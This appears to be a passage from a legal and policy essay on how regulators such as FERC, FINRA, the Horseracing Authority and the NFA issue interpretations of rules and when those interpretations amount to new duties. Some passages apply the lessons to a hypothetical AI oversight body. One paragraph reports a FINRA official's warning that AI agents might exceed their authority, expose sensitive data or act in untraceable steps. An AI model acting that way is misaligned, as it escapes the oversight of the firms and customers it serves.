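It is harder to decide whether that reason rests on a fair reading of "essential". Suppose an insurer requires a shopkeeper to lock away any key "essential to opening the shop", and the shopkeeper has two identical keys. Strictly speaking, neither key is essential, because the other one would do. On that reading, the shopkeeper could leave both keys on the counter, and buying the second key would have exempted the first, which few people would think the insurer meant.

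The drafting team didn't accept that result either, since it agreed that redundancy was irrelevant. But if a company has to ignore its other consoles and laptops when deciding whether a device is essential, the laptop an engineer is using to control a power plant looks essential. NERC's concession about redundancy therefore largely supports FERC's reading.

The companies' position still has some merit. In ordinary speech, people don't call a tool necessary just because they are using it, and San Diego Gas & Electric had a point when it distinguished an essential function from the device that performs it. FERC also did not answer Duke's practical objection, since its order does not explain how a company could put six walls around a laptop in someone's home.

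On balance, FERC chose a defensible reading of an unclear phrase, and the charge that it amended the standard mostly fails. Its case would have been stronger if it had left out the guideline. The remand had limited legal effect because it neither changed the wording of CIP-002 nor put a new interpretation in place. Its practical effect was probably greater, since an auditor who read FERC's statement that a laptop in use for control was within the standard would be unlikely to ignore it. Companies had voted twice on NERC's interpretation but had no vote on FERC's view.

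### Wiring and protection systems

FERC remanded a second interpretation on the same day, and had a stronger case for doing so. Progress Energy, another utility, had asked whether CIP-006 required a six-wall border around network cables that ran outside a secured area. NERC said it did not, because the standard applied to "cyber assets", and NERC's glossary included "communication networks" in that term but did not mention wiring.

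In FERC's *Order Remanding Proposed Interpretation of Reliability Standard CIP-006-4* (2013), the commissioners replied that a communication network cannot work without something to carry the signals. They quoted two dictionaries, one of which defined a network as computers and other equipment "connected by communication lines". They again cited NERC's guideline, which treated cabling as part of a cyber asset. An audit had found cables under unsecured floor panels between a data center and a control room, and an intruder might have used them to reach critical systems.

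NERC's answer also conflicted with an earlier interpretation of the same requirement, which FERC had approved in July 2010, as the law firm Balch & Bingham reported in *FERC Approves NERC’s Interpretation of CIP-006, Requirement 1.1* (2010). That interpretation explicitly covered wiring outside a secured area and let companies use measures such as encryption where they could not build an enclosure. NERC now said the earlier drafting team had merely assumed the requirement applied to wiring. FERC pointed out that people had objected at the time to covering wiring, and that NERC had gone ahead anyway.

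Even Alrich called the wiring case a straightforward disagreement about what the standard said. Here FERC's review prevented the industry from reversing an approved interpretation by voting for a contradictory one. Encryption also gave companies a workable way to comply, which FERC did not offer to users of remote laptops.

FERC could have approved the narrow reading of "essential" and ordered NERC to write a rule for laptops. This is how it had proposed in 2010 to handle the question about PRC-005-1, the protection system standard. This approach would have answered Alrich's criticism, since any new duty would have gone to an industry ballot.

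The difference was that FERC thought the wording of CIP-002 already covered a laptop in use for control, whereas it accepted that PRC-005-1 did not cover everything it should. Approving NERC's answer would also have allowed companies to stop protecting such laptops until a new rule took effect. In 2013 Alrich expected the version of the standard then in force to last at least another two years.

### What replaced the phrase

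The remands seem to have discouraged NERC's volunteers. Alrich reported in May 2013 that he had stopped seeing meeting notices from the cybersecurity interpretation team. He believed the team was waiting for FERC to clarify its use of the guideline. The team's members had tried to stay within the "four corners of the standard", and they had little reason to continue if FERC might judge their work against other documents.

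By then NERC had written a replacement for the disputed phrase. It filed Version 5 of the cybersecurity standards on January 31, 2013, seven weeks before the remands, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Issues NOPR to Approve NERC’s Proposed CIP Version 5 Reliability Standards* (2013). FERC proposed to approve Version 5 on April 18 and approved it that November in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*. CIP-002-4, the version named in FERC's order, never took effect.

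Version 5 dropped the test of whether a device was essential. Companies instead had to ask whether its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Including "misuse" addressed the Ohio staff's concern about a laptop that matters only if an attacker controls it. Under the new definition, companies also had to disregard redundancy in the affected equipment. Alrich thought the change might reverse the answer to Duke's first question, because Version 5 listed several of the old examples as services whose supporting devices companies had to protect.

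The 15-minute test also raised questions about which devices it would exclude. FERC approved the definition but ordered NERC to survey how companies applied it, and discussed the survey further in its *Order on Clarification and Rehearing* (2014). The survey allowed FERC to learn how the new wording worked in practice without waiting for a company to request an interpretation.

For remote access, Version 5 required companies to place an intermediate computer between the user and the protected network. An engineer at home would connect a laptop to that computer instead of directly to the control system. This largely removed the need for six walls around the laptop, which had been Duke's main concern.

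The standards took longer to address laptops that staff or contractors carry into a facility and plug in. FERC's *Revised Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2016) approved controls for portable devices, including laptops and thumb drives, at the more important facilities. It also settled how NERC would deal with communication networks, the term at issue in the wiring case. Both changes went through NERC's process for amending standards, and FERC approved them almost six years after Duke first sent in its question.

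## How FINRA staff answer questions about FINRA rules

A securities firm that is unsure what a FINRA rule means can phone or write to a FINRA lawyer. The written answer is called an interpretive letter, and FINRA's staff can send it without an industry vote or a public comment period. The SEC reviews an interpretation only if it amounts to a new rule, which FINRA then has to file. FINRA's staff can therefore answer much faster than NERC, but outsiders have little chance to object.

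### Asking the question

FINRA expects a firm to check its published guidance first and then call the Office of General Counsel, whose lawyers can often settle a question by phone. Callers generally have to identify themselves, and they cannot rely on the answer as the staff's formal position. If a question is too complex for a call, the caller submits it in writing. Most published replies went to brokers, their lawyers or trade associations, but the instructions do not require the requester to be a member. For example, in 1999 the staff wrote to the National Employment Lawyers Association about an arbitration rule.

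A written request must identify the parties, describe the facts fully, name the rule, explain what is unclear about it and mention any earlier contact with the staff. The staff acknowledge the request, name the lawyer handling it and warn that FINRA may publish a written reply. They may then answer in writing or by phone, or decline to answer. If they ask for more information and do not get it within two or three weeks, they may treat the request as withdrawn.

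FINRA staff reject requests that are anonymous, leave out facts, describe an activity vaguely or do not ask about a specific rule. They also refuse questions connected with a FINRA examination, disciplinary case, lawsuit or arbitration, including any that the firm expects. They will not advise on specific conduct that has already occurred or promise that FINRA won't take enforcement action.

FINRA does not explain these refusals, but the refusal to answer questions about past conduct is easy to defend. A staff lawyer who answered would be prejudging a possible disciplinary case after hearing only the firm's account. Firms could also act first and seek approval later. But the refusal also means that the procedure cannot settle disputes about what a firm has already done, which are often the disputes outsiders care about.

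A firm describes what it plans to do, and FINRA's staff tell it whether the rule allows the plan. This is close to confirming that a company's chosen method satisfies a standard, which NERC won't do. An interpretive letter is therefore part interpretation and part compliance guidance. That makes it more useful to the firm that asked, but other firms may struggle to tell which facts mattered.

### What a reply is worth

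The letters carry a standard disclaimer that they contain only staff opinions, which FINRA's board has not reviewed or endorsed. Each letter covers only the issues raised, based on the facts described. FINRA also tells firms to consider whether their own circumstances or a later rule change mean they need new guidance.

A staff letter does not formally bind FINRA's board, the SEC or a court. It still gives the firm that asked considerable practical protection, because FINRA would find it awkward to punish a firm for doing exactly what its staff had accepted in writing. A competitor with similar plans gets less protection, because FINRA could point to any difference in the facts.

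FINRA lists several forms of guidance, including letters, in *Interpreting the Rules* and elsewhere on its website. The table compares these forms with a rule amendment.

| Form | Who issues it | Public comment | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive letter | FINRA staff | No | Staff opinion on one set of facts |
| Regulatory notice | FINRA | Only if the notice invites it, as when FINRA floats a new rule | Explains or announces rules but cannot amend them |
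| FAQ | FINRA staff | No | General explanation, with no new duties |
| Exemptive letter | FINRA staff | No | Frees the applicant from a rule, often on conditions |
| Rule amendment | FINRA, usually with SEC approval | Yes | Binds every member |

A firm that requests an exemptive letter accepts that the rule applies to it and wants to be excused from it. If the firm instead hopes FINRA staff will say that the rule does not prohibit its plan, it requests an interpretive letter.

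FINRA also passes on to its members some interpretations that SEC staff have made of the SEC's own financial rules. These are chiefly the net capital rule, which requires brokers to keep enough liquid assets to pay their debts, and the customer protection rule, which requires them to safeguard customers' cash and securities. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Updates Guidance on Financial and Operational Rules*, a regulatory news item, describes a batch of these interpretations that the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets had sent to FINRA. One topic was how a broker should account for a services arrangement with its parent company.

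### Showing investors another fund's returns

A series of letters shows how far the staff can change its position without a rule change. Suppose a manager has run a pension plan's account for ten years and now opens a mutual fund with the same strategy. The fund has no track record, so its distributor wants to show buyers the pension account's returns, which FINRA calls related performance. These returns can help buyers judge the manager, but they can also mislead, because a manager with six accounts could show only the best one.

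Rule 2210 requires brokers' communications with the public to be fair and balanced and to give a sound basis for evaluating an investment. Staff at the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007, objected to related performance in fund advertising from at least 1992. Staff later varied their treatment of it by product and audience.

| Date | Product | Who would see the figures | Answer |
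|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Hedge funds | Any investor | No |
| December 2003 | Private funds limited to wealthy investors | Those investors only | Yes |
| September 2004 | Private funds with up to 100 owners | Large institutions only | No |
| May 2015 | Mutual funds | Institutions only | Yes |
| June 2017 | Closed-end funds on continuous sale | Institutions only | Yes |
| April 2018 | Variable annuities and life insurance | Institutions only | Yes |
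| September 2020 | Private funds with up to 100 owners | Institutions only | Yes |

In FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Michael D. Udoff, Securities Industry Association* (2003), the staff refused to make an exception for hedge funds on procedural grounds. NASD had proposed in 1998 to allow related performance in some sales material, and the proposal was still pending. The staff thought it would be wrong to create the exception by interpretation, and that the proposal was the "appropriate venue" for the question.

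Less than three months later, the staff made an exception. Lawyers for Credit Suisse First Boston had pointed out that investors often have to commit money to a private equity fund when it opens, before it has any results to show. In FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Yukako Kawata, Davis Polk & Wardwell* (2003), the staff said they would not object to related performance in sales material for 3(c)(7) funds. These are private funds open almost exclusively to "qualified purchasers", such as individuals with at least $5 million in investments. The material could go only to qualified purchasers. The staff explained that their October answer had concerned hedge funds in general, including some that ordinary investors could buy.

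A broker then asked for the same treatment for 3(c)(1) funds, which can have up to 100 owners and do not have to meet that wealth test. The broker offered to show the figures only to large institutions. The staff refused in FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Budge Collins, Collins/Bay Island Securities* (2004), because other investors in the same fund would not get the information and because material written for institutions might reach less sophisticated buyers. They added that their position depended on the type of fund, regardless of who received the material.

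The largest step came when Hartford Funds, a mutual fund distributor, asked to show related performance to institutional investors. That category includes brokers and investment advisers, who may recommend the funds to their customers. Hartford offered ten conditions, recorded in FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Edward P. Macdonald, Hartford Funds Distributors, LLC* (2015). Hartford would include every account with a substantially similar strategy, to prevent cherry-picking, and show returns after fees from the start of the strategy to the latest quarter. If the fund was more than a year old, its own results would be more prominent than the related performance. Hartford would label the material for institutions only and would not give it to anyone who intended to pass it on to retail investors. The staff agreed that the plan was consistent with Rule 2210 but kept the general ban for retail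 material.

In FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Clair Pagnano, K&L Gates LLP* (2017), the staff applied the same reasoning to closed-end funds that sell shares continuously. In a footnote, they extended the answer to a related class of funds that did not include the requester, so that part of the letter worked much like a general rule.

FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Jason P. Ellison, Foreside Fund Services, LLC* (2020) permits related performance in institutional material about 3(c)(1) funds, which the staff had refused to allow in 2004. The staff distinguished the earlier refusal by saying that Rule 2210 allows institutional communications to include information that retail investors do not get. That addresses the concern about unequal treatment, but the only response to the concern about leaks is a label and an instruction not to share the material. The staff also accepted figures from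 an account that had closed in 2017, though earlier letters had required current ones. Although the staff distinguished the two cases, they had changed their position, because the answer now depended on the audience rather than the type of fund.

The staff treated back-tested performance similarly. A back-test calculates what an index would have earned before anyone created it, so its designer can choose rules already known to have worked. FINRA's *Interpretive Letter to Bradley J. Swenson, ALPS Distributors, Inc* (2013) allowed such figures in institutional material about exchange-traded products that passively follow an index. The distributor had to show at least ten years of data, deduct fees, and disclose that the figures were hypothetical and benefited from hindsight. FINRA's *Interpretive letter to Meredith F. Henning, Foreside* (2019) extended this to a mutual fund that tracks an index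 but again kept the retail ban.

### Interpretation or amendment?

Two law firms described the Hartford letter differently. In *FINRA Allows Use of Related Performance Information in Communications Regarding Mutual Funds*, WilmerHale told clients that distributors could now give institutions related performance figures "for the first time". K&L Gates wrote in *FINRA Relaxes Restrictions on Related Performance in Institutional Communications* (2015) that giving institutions these figures for due diligence had long been common practice, and that the letter made it clearer that this was legal. The letter sounds like an amendment in WilmerHale's account and more like an interpretation in K&L Gates'. Neither firm was a neutral observer, since FINRA had copied WilmerHale lawyers on the letter and K&L Gates had raised the practice in comments on Rule 2210 the year before.

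The staff have a reasonable defense, because the ban was itself their reading of general words such as "fair and balanced", and what is fair to show a professional may be unfair to show a retiree. But a distributor that had obeyed the ban could not have worked out any of the new permission's ten conditions from those words. In October 2003 the staff themselves thought the question belonged in a rule proposal, which also counts against them.

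Hartford's request is dated five days before the reply, and the requests of 2017 and 2020 are each dated one day before theirs. Drafting and checking a dozen conditions takes more than a day, so the firms had presumably agreed on the terms privately with the staff before sending the final version. Investors who disliked Hartford's conditions had no formal opportunity to object before FINRA issued the letter. By contrast, Duke Energy waited 32 months and got no approved answer, but anyone could read and criticize NERC's drafts.

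### A change that needed the SEC

Rule 2210 expressly prohibited forecasts of an investment's returns, with a few exceptions, so the staff could not allow them by letter and FINRA had to amend the rule. FINRA raised the idea in a notice in February 2017, according to Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission suspended that approval days later to review the matter. FINRA filed again in February 2026, and the SEC approved the amendment that October, more than nine years after the first notice.

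This time the public could comment. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reported that NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, said it could not support the proposal without more protection for retail investors. NASAA wanted brokers to have procedures ensuring that retail recipients had the expertise to understand projections, and to give retail investors projections only when making a recommendation.

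FINRA's revision mostly moved in the opposite direction from NASAA's requests. It added a duty to keep records of where projections came from, but dropped an explicit "reasonable basis" requirement and two disclosure requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Amends Its Proposal to Allow Projected Performance in Communications* (2026). FINRA argued that existing standards already covered what it had removed. It also said that projections should go only to investors able to evaluate them, but the three main conditions that Almazora lists include neither of NASAA's requests. NASAA could still put its objections on the record, and FINRA had to answer them.

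The amendment covers only projections and targeted returns, a limit that Mondaq's *Take Two FINRA Revisits Proposal to Align Rule 2210* pointed out in the proposal. Firms that want to show related or back-tested performance still have to rely on the letters.

### How many letters FINRA publishes

The index in FINRA's *Interpretive Letters* lists about 230 letters, the oldest from December 1988.

| Period | Letters listed |
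|---|---|
| 1988–1999 | 83 |
| 2000–2009 | 121 |
| 2010–2019 | 22 |
| 2020–October 2026 | 4 |

The staff issued 33 letters in 2001, more than in any other year, and the most recent letter dates from April 2023. Six of the 26 letters since 2010 concern related or back-tested performance.

FINRA now clearly publishes fewer written answers, but the number of questions may not have fallen. The index leaves out phone calls, requests the staff declined to answer and any replies FINRA chose not to publish. Firms may be asking less because three decades of letters and FAQs have already answered the common questions, or lawyers may prefer a quick call that leaves no public record. The figures are also approximate, because the index seems to list a few letters under two rules and includes some that the staff sent to many firms as reminders.

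FINRA has become more open about who asks it questions about its rules. It withheld the requester's name in 27 of the 32 oldest letters, but in only one letter since 2010.

### Guidance on AI without new rules

None of the letters since 2010 appears to be about AI, judging by their titles and topics. FINRA has addressed it through reports and notices instead, beginning with a June 2020 report on AI in the securities industry. In June 2024 it reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. For example, a chatbot's message to a customer has to be as fair and balanced as one from a human broker. The notice created no new requirements.

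FINRA discussed AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, in its 2026 oversight report and in a January 2026 post by Greg Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026), firms were exploring agents that monitor trading for fraud, write software and execute orders. Ruppert warned that agents might exceed their authority, expose sensitive data or make decisions in so many steps that nobody could trace them. He invited firms to describe their work with agents to help FINRA shape future guidance.

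This approach let FINRA respond while firms were still experimenting, whereas its amendment on projections took most of a decade. But firms cannot tell from a list of risks how much supervision is enough. InvestmentNews reported that strong supervision, clear limits on an agent's authority and good logging were "emerging as baseline expectations", although FINRA had not changed its rules. If examiners start to treat those expectations as requirements, firms will have the same complaint that power companies had about NERC's compliance notices.

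A firm that wanted a definite answer could ask for an interpretive letter, but that procedure is poorly suited to AI agents. The staff need complete facts and may want a new request if the facts change significantly. A firm might replace the model behind its agent several times a year, and each new version could behave differently from the one it described to FINRA.

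## Fiero v. FINRA and the duty to file interpretations with the regulator

FINRA must file an interpretation of one of its rules with the SEC if it goes beyond what the rule already implies. FINRA itself decides whether an interpretation does so and which type of filing to make. One type takes effect immediately, and the other only after public comment and SEC approval. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA's predecessor had chosen the wrong type in 1990. Congress set different terms for the private bodies that regulate horse racing and futures trading.

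### When a reading counts as a rule change

The SEC's *§ 240.19b–4* (2014), usually called Rule 19b-4, treats an SRO's "stated policy, practice, or interpretation" as a proposed rule change unless it is "reasonably and fairly implied by an existing rule" or concerns only how the SRO runs itself.

An interpretation counts as "stated" only if it is generally available to the SRO's members or to a group of them. It must also set or change a "standard, limit, or guideline" about their rights and duties, or about what a rule means and how the SRO enforces it. A notice to all brokers could qualify, but a lawyer's answer to one broker over the phone would not.

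If the SRO's board approves an interpretation, it counts as a rule change unless the existing rule implies it, even if no member sees it. That may be one reason FINRA's staff letters carry a disclaimer that the board has not reviewed them.

Rule 19b-4 does not define "reasonably and fairly implied". A sensible test is whether a careful member could have worked out the interpretation from the rule alone. Suppose a hypothetical FINRA rule required brokers to answer customer complaints "promptly". If FINRA announced that waiting a year is not prompt, it would be stating what members already knew. The case for filing would be much stronger if FINRA announced that "promptly" means within ten business days, because five or fifteen days would also be a reasonable reading and no broker could have worked out the number from the rule.

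### Three routes for one interpretation

Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act (in the U.S. Code under *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*) sets the filing procedures and deadlines. The table applies the ten-day reading to each route, assuming that FINRA acts on March 1 and that the SEC publishes notice of any filing on March 15.

| Route | What FINRA has to believe | When the ten-day limit takes effect | The SEC's deadlines |
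|---|---|---|---|
| No filing | "Promptly" already implies ten days | March 1 | None |
| Filing with immediate effect | The limit goes beyond the rule but still interprets it | March 1 | May suspend the limit through April 29 |
| Filing with prior approval | The limit changes the rule | On approval, normally no earlier than April 14 | Must approve, reject or open proceedings by April 29; must finish any proceedings by September 11 |

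If FINRA publishes the limit in a notice or an FAQ without filing it, the SEC has no filing to review. The SEC could still use its general power to change FINRA's rules, and a broker whom FINRA disciplined for answering on the twelfth day could argue on appeal that FINRA had never properly adopted the limit.

With an immediately effective filing, the SEC publishes a notice and the public can comment, but brokers already have to comply. The SEC has 60 days from the date of filing to suspend the change. If it does, it must hold proceedings to decide whether to approve or reject the change. A suspension does not undo the weeks in which the limit was in force, so a broker who missed it in March could still be disciplined. The SEC (2021) used this power to suspend changes to the fees an exchange charged for one of its data products.

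Under prior approval, people can comment on a proposal before anyone has to comply with it. The SEC normally can't approve a proposal until at least 30 days after publishing it. It has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open proceedings, and can extend that by another 45. Proceedings can last until 180 days after publication, or 240 with an extension, which is about as long as FERC took in the Duke Energy laptop matter. If the SEC misses a deadline, the proposal counts as approved. The SEC must approve any change that is consistent with the securities laws, so it could not reject a ten-day period merely because it would have chosen five.

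A proposal can take longer than these limits, as FINRA's amendment on investment projections did after the commission suspended its staff's approval.

Rule 19b-4 already exempts from filing any reading that a rule fairly implies, so the immediate route covers readings that go further than the rule but still concern its "meaning, administration, or enforcement." An SRO with a doubtful reading will want to put it in this category, because the alternative is months of comments and a possible refusal. The Fiero case concerned how far the category extends.

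### The Fieros' unpaid fine

The facts are in the Second Circuit's *John J. Fiero and Fiero Brothers, Inc. v. FINRA* (2011). In February 1998 the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, brought a disciplinary case against John Fiero and his New York brokerage. In December 2000 a hearing panel found that they had violated the main federal ban on securities fraud and several NASD rules. It expelled the firm, barred Fiero from working for any other member firm and fined the two of them $1 million plus costs. The NASD's internal appeals body upheld the decision in 2002. Fiero and his firm did not appeal to the SEC or pay the fine and costs.

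Brokers usually pay their fines because the NASD can expel them if they don't, which would put them out of business. The NASD had already expelled the Fieros, so the threat of expulsion gave them no reason to pay.

The NASD therefore sued them in a New York state court in December 2003. It argued that they had agreed to its rules, including its fines, when they signed their registration forms. It won a judgment of about $1.33 million, but on February 7, 2008, New York's highest court ruled that only federal courts could hear such a claim. The next day the Fieros asked a federal court to declare that FINRA had no power to sue for its fines in any court. FINRA countersued for the money and won in 2009. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed that decision on October 5, 2011.

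FINRA said its power to sue came from the Securities Exchange Act and from a filing the NASD had made with the SEC in 1990. The court rejected the argument from the act because Congress had authorized SROs to fine their members but had not mentioned lawsuits to collect the money, although the same act explicitly lets the SEC go to court for penalties. The court also gave weight to the fact that, as far as the judges could tell, neither the NASD nor any other SRO had claimed such a power before 1990.

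### Why the label did not fit

In April 1990 the NASD notified the SEC that it would pursue "other available means" of collecting fines imposed from July 1 of that year, which might include using collection agencies or seeking court judgments. The NASD designated this as a "stated policy" on enforcing an existing rule, so the policy took effect on filing. The SEC did not disapprove it, and the NASD sent its members a notice explaining it.

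The Second Circuit found that FINRA had overstated the filing's effect. In 1990 the NASD announced how it would use a power it apparently assumed it already had, rather than asking the SEC for a new one. Since the judges had just found no such power in the act, the policy had no legal basis.

The court then assumed, for the sake of argument, that the filing could have created the power, and asked whether the NASD had used the right procedure. A substantive rule creates new rights or duties, and an SRO must put it through public comment and SEC approval. An interpretive rule only clarifies existing rights or duties. The court held that the classification depends on the substance of the change, not the NASD's label.

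On substance, the evidence was against FINRA. Before 1990 no statute or rule had authorized the NASD to sue for fines, and it had long refrained from doing so. Even in 1998, eight years after the filing, it asked the SEC to help it get court orders against people who had not paid. The SEC agreed, but only in cases that it had affirmed on appeal and that met other conditions. The NASD's suit against the Fieros was reportedly the first it had brought under its 1990 policy.

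The court concluded that the filing was a new substantive rule that affected the rights of barred and suspended members "to stay out of the industry and not pay the fines". Because the NASD had filed it under the wrong heading, it had never properly become a rule and could not authorize the lawsuit.

The NASD's label has some merit, since a right not to pay a fine sounds strange. The Fieros already owed the money, and suing for a debt is a normal way to enforce it. The statute lets policies on "enforcement" take effect immediately, and the 1990 filing did not change what any broker had to do at work.

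The court still had the better argument. Before the filing, brokers who left the industry could ignore a fine if they never came back, but afterwards they could face a court judgment for a million dollars. That is a large change in a member's legal position, and nothing in the existing rules suggested it.

In a footnote, the judges declined to say whether a properly adopted rule could have given FINRA the power to sue. The policy might therefore have been valid if it had gone through comment and approval in 1990, though the court's reading of the act makes that far from certain.

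A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Second Circuit Holds That FINRA Cannot Use the Courts*, described the result as a gap in enforcement because FINRA could impose fines but not collect them in court. The firm expected the effect to be limited mainly to a narrow but important set of cases. These presumably involve people who, like Fiero, no longer need to be FINRA members.

### New duties described as clarifications

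An SRO can make the NASD's mistake in good faith, because people who have worked with a rule for years tend to think it has always meant what they take it to mean.

*Fiero* suggests that an outsider who suspects a clarification is really a new duty can ask what members could lawfully do the day before the announcement that they cannot do the day after, and whether the SRO had previously acted as if its reading were true. The ten-day limit on answering complaints would look like a clarification if FINRA had disciplined brokers for years for missing it, but it would look new if its examiners had accepted replies after three weeks. An AI body could face the same test. If it had let several developers continue small training runs during a "halt", it could not convincingly announce that "halt" had always ruled them out.

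It is difficult to find someone to ask these questions in time. The SEC let the 1990 filing stand, and no court rejected the label until the NASD sued someone with a million dollars at stake and no wish to return to the industry. An interpretation that an SRO never files is even less likely to attract attention, because the SEC gets no notice of it.

Litigation like the Fieros' also protects only against readings that are too strict. A member that gets a lenient reading will not challenge it in court, and the customers or members of the public who lose protection will rarely be parties to a case. The lenient answer to Duke Energy's question never took effect, because FERC had to approve it first. Under the SEC's rules, an SRO could have filed the same answer as an interpretation and applied it that day, and the agency would have had 60 days to notice the problem. For AI commitments, where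 the people at risk are mostly outside the industry, FERC's arrangement offers better protection.

### Horse racing guidance

Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in December 2020. The Act put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of anti-doping and racetrack safety rules, under Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervision. The Authority has since faced constitutional challenges.

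Under the act as codified, no rule of the Authority takes effect until the FTC has published it, taken comments and approved it. The FTC has 60 days from publication to decide. But guidance that interprets an existing rule, or states a policy on enforcing one, takes effect on the day the Authority submits it to the FTC. Unlike the securities statute, this provision does not include a power to suspend guidance.

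The racing act is stricter than the securities statute about what guidance can cover. The securities statute lists interpretations and administrative matters as alternatives, so an SRO can put any genuine interpretation into effect immediately. Under the racing act, guidance must interpret a rule or state a policy, and it must also relate "solely" to the Authority's own administration or to a subject the FTC has specified by rule. Read literally, that would prevent the Authority from using guidance to explain a limit on medication unless the FTC had first specified that subject by rule.

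The FTC also specified in its *Procedures for Submission of Rules Under the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act* (2021) that guidance does not have the force of law. An interpretation that would have that force counts as a modification of the rule, and the FTC has to approve it first.

Suppose a racing rule required trainers to report injuries "promptly", and the FTC had allowed guidance on the subject. The Authority could announce that it considers 24 hours prompt. If a trainer took 30 hours, the Authority could not win a case just by citing the guidance. It would have to show that 30 hours was not prompt under the rule itself. It would need the FTC's approval to make the 24-hour limit binding.

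This is a sensible tradeoff, because the Authority can explain itself quickly as long as it does not claim to be making law. It also gives the Authority less reason to mislabel a new duty as "guidance", since the label deprives the duty of legal force. Most trainers would probably still report within 24 hours, though, to avoid an argument with the body that can punish them. Power companies had the same experience with NERC's compliance notices.

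The racing act expressly allows the Authority to sue in federal court to enforce its civil sanctions, so it also avoids the problem that made FINRA lose its case.

### Futures regulation and the ten-day rule

The National Futures Association (NFA) regulates firms that deal in futures and other derivatives, under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The NFA publishes interpretive notices, which explain in detail what its short compliance rules require.

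The Commodity Exchange Act defines an association's "rules" broadly to include its charter, bylaws and any corresponding instruments, "whatever the name". NFA must submit every change or addition to its rules to the CFTC. It can put the change into effect ten days after the CFTC receives it, unless the CFTC decides within that time to review it or NFA asks for approval.

If the CFTC reviews a rule change, it has 180 days to approve the change or begin proceedings to disapprove it, and a year from receipt to finish those proceedings. If it misses either deadline, NFA can put the rule into effect until the CFTC disapproves it. The CFTC can also cancel an existing rule after notice and a hearing.

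NFA sends its interpretive notices through this process. In 2015 the CFTC approved a new notice that NFA had submitted for review (DerivSource, 2015). NFA also files some changes with the SEC, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; National Futures Association; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2023) covers a rule and its interpretive notice on money laundering in a single filing.

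NFA therefore gains little by calling a new duty an interpretation, because new duties and interpretations go to the same agency on the same timetable. This matters because NFA's interpretive notices do contain duties. In October 2025, NFA proposed to repeal Interpretive Notice 9073, on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. According to Alston & Bird's *NFA Proposes Repeal of Interpretive Notice on Members’ Digital-Asset Risk Disclosures* (2025), the repeal would remove prescriptive requirements to disclose risks. If so, the notice must have imposed requirements itself, not just explained existing ones.

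The system's weakness is that ten days gives anyone outside NFA very little time to respond, and the act does not require public comment before a change takes effect. NFA used the ten-day procedure on February 27, 2024, for changes to a questionnaire that its members fill in. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, could not consult its members before the time ran out, according to its *IAA Letter to NFA on Proposed Amendments to Member Questionnaire* (2024). It sent comments anyway and asked NFA and the CFTC to consider them.

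A dispute in 2025 went better for the objectors. On April 21, NFA submitted Interpretive Notice 9083, on how firms should supervise their associated persons, such as salespeople. K&L Gates' *NFA Proposes Guidance on Diligent Supervision of Associated Persons* (2025) described it as providing both guidance and minimum standards. A firm can ignore guidance but not a minimum standard.

The Managed Funds Association (2025), which represents hedge funds and private credit funds, asked the CFTC on May 1 to review the notice and reject it unless NFA revised it considerably. It objected mainly to a footnote saying that firms that did not have to record phone calls and other conversations "should consider" whether keeping records of them might be appropriate. The association argued that no rule required this and that NFA's examiners would come to expect it. It also complained that the notice would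 make firms write down specific supervisory procedures for each activity of each associated person. In its view, NFA was imposing new demands through a "highly abbreviated rulemaking process".

The association was hardly neutral, since its members would have had to pay for the extra supervision. It had also raised its concerns with NFA before the filing, so the ten days were not its only chance to be heard. But it was right about the footnote. Although "should consider" is worded as advice, a firm that had to explain to an examiner why it kept no records would not see it as optional.

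NFA withdrew the notice the same day, ten days after submitting it, following feedback from market participants, according to Sidley Austin's *NFA Withdraws Interpretive Notice 9083 Regarding Supervision of Associated Persons* (2025). The CFTC never had to rule on whether NFA was interpreting its rules or adding to them.

Changes that relax supervision are less likely to meet organized resistance. Katten's *NFA Seeks to Ease Member Requirements Regarding Annual Questionnaire Filings* (2026) reported that NFA again used the ten-day provision on June 1, 2026, when it submitted an amendment to its notice on branch offices. Since July 1, one manager has been able to supervise several branches, and to do so remotely, according to Ropes & Gray's *NFA Eases Regulatory Burdens* (2026). The change may well be reasonable now that so much work is online. But the firms that follow NFA's filings had no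 reason to object, and a customer who preferred a manager on site would have had ten days to learn of the proposal and persuade the CFTC to review it.

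## Alpine Securities v. FINRA and the constitutional limits on private regulators

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body, and appeals courts disagree about how that limit applies to enforcement. These cases would pose little legal risk to an AI body that only advised on what developers' commitments mean, but a government agency would need real control over a body whose interpretations decided which developers paid fines.

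### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, and neither may hand that power to a private company. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may help the government do its work, but they may exercise government power only under the control of a government agency.

Two Supreme Court cases about coal show how much regulatory power Congress can give private groups. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. It objected that the law gave private businesses power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission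 could approve, reject or change each proposal.

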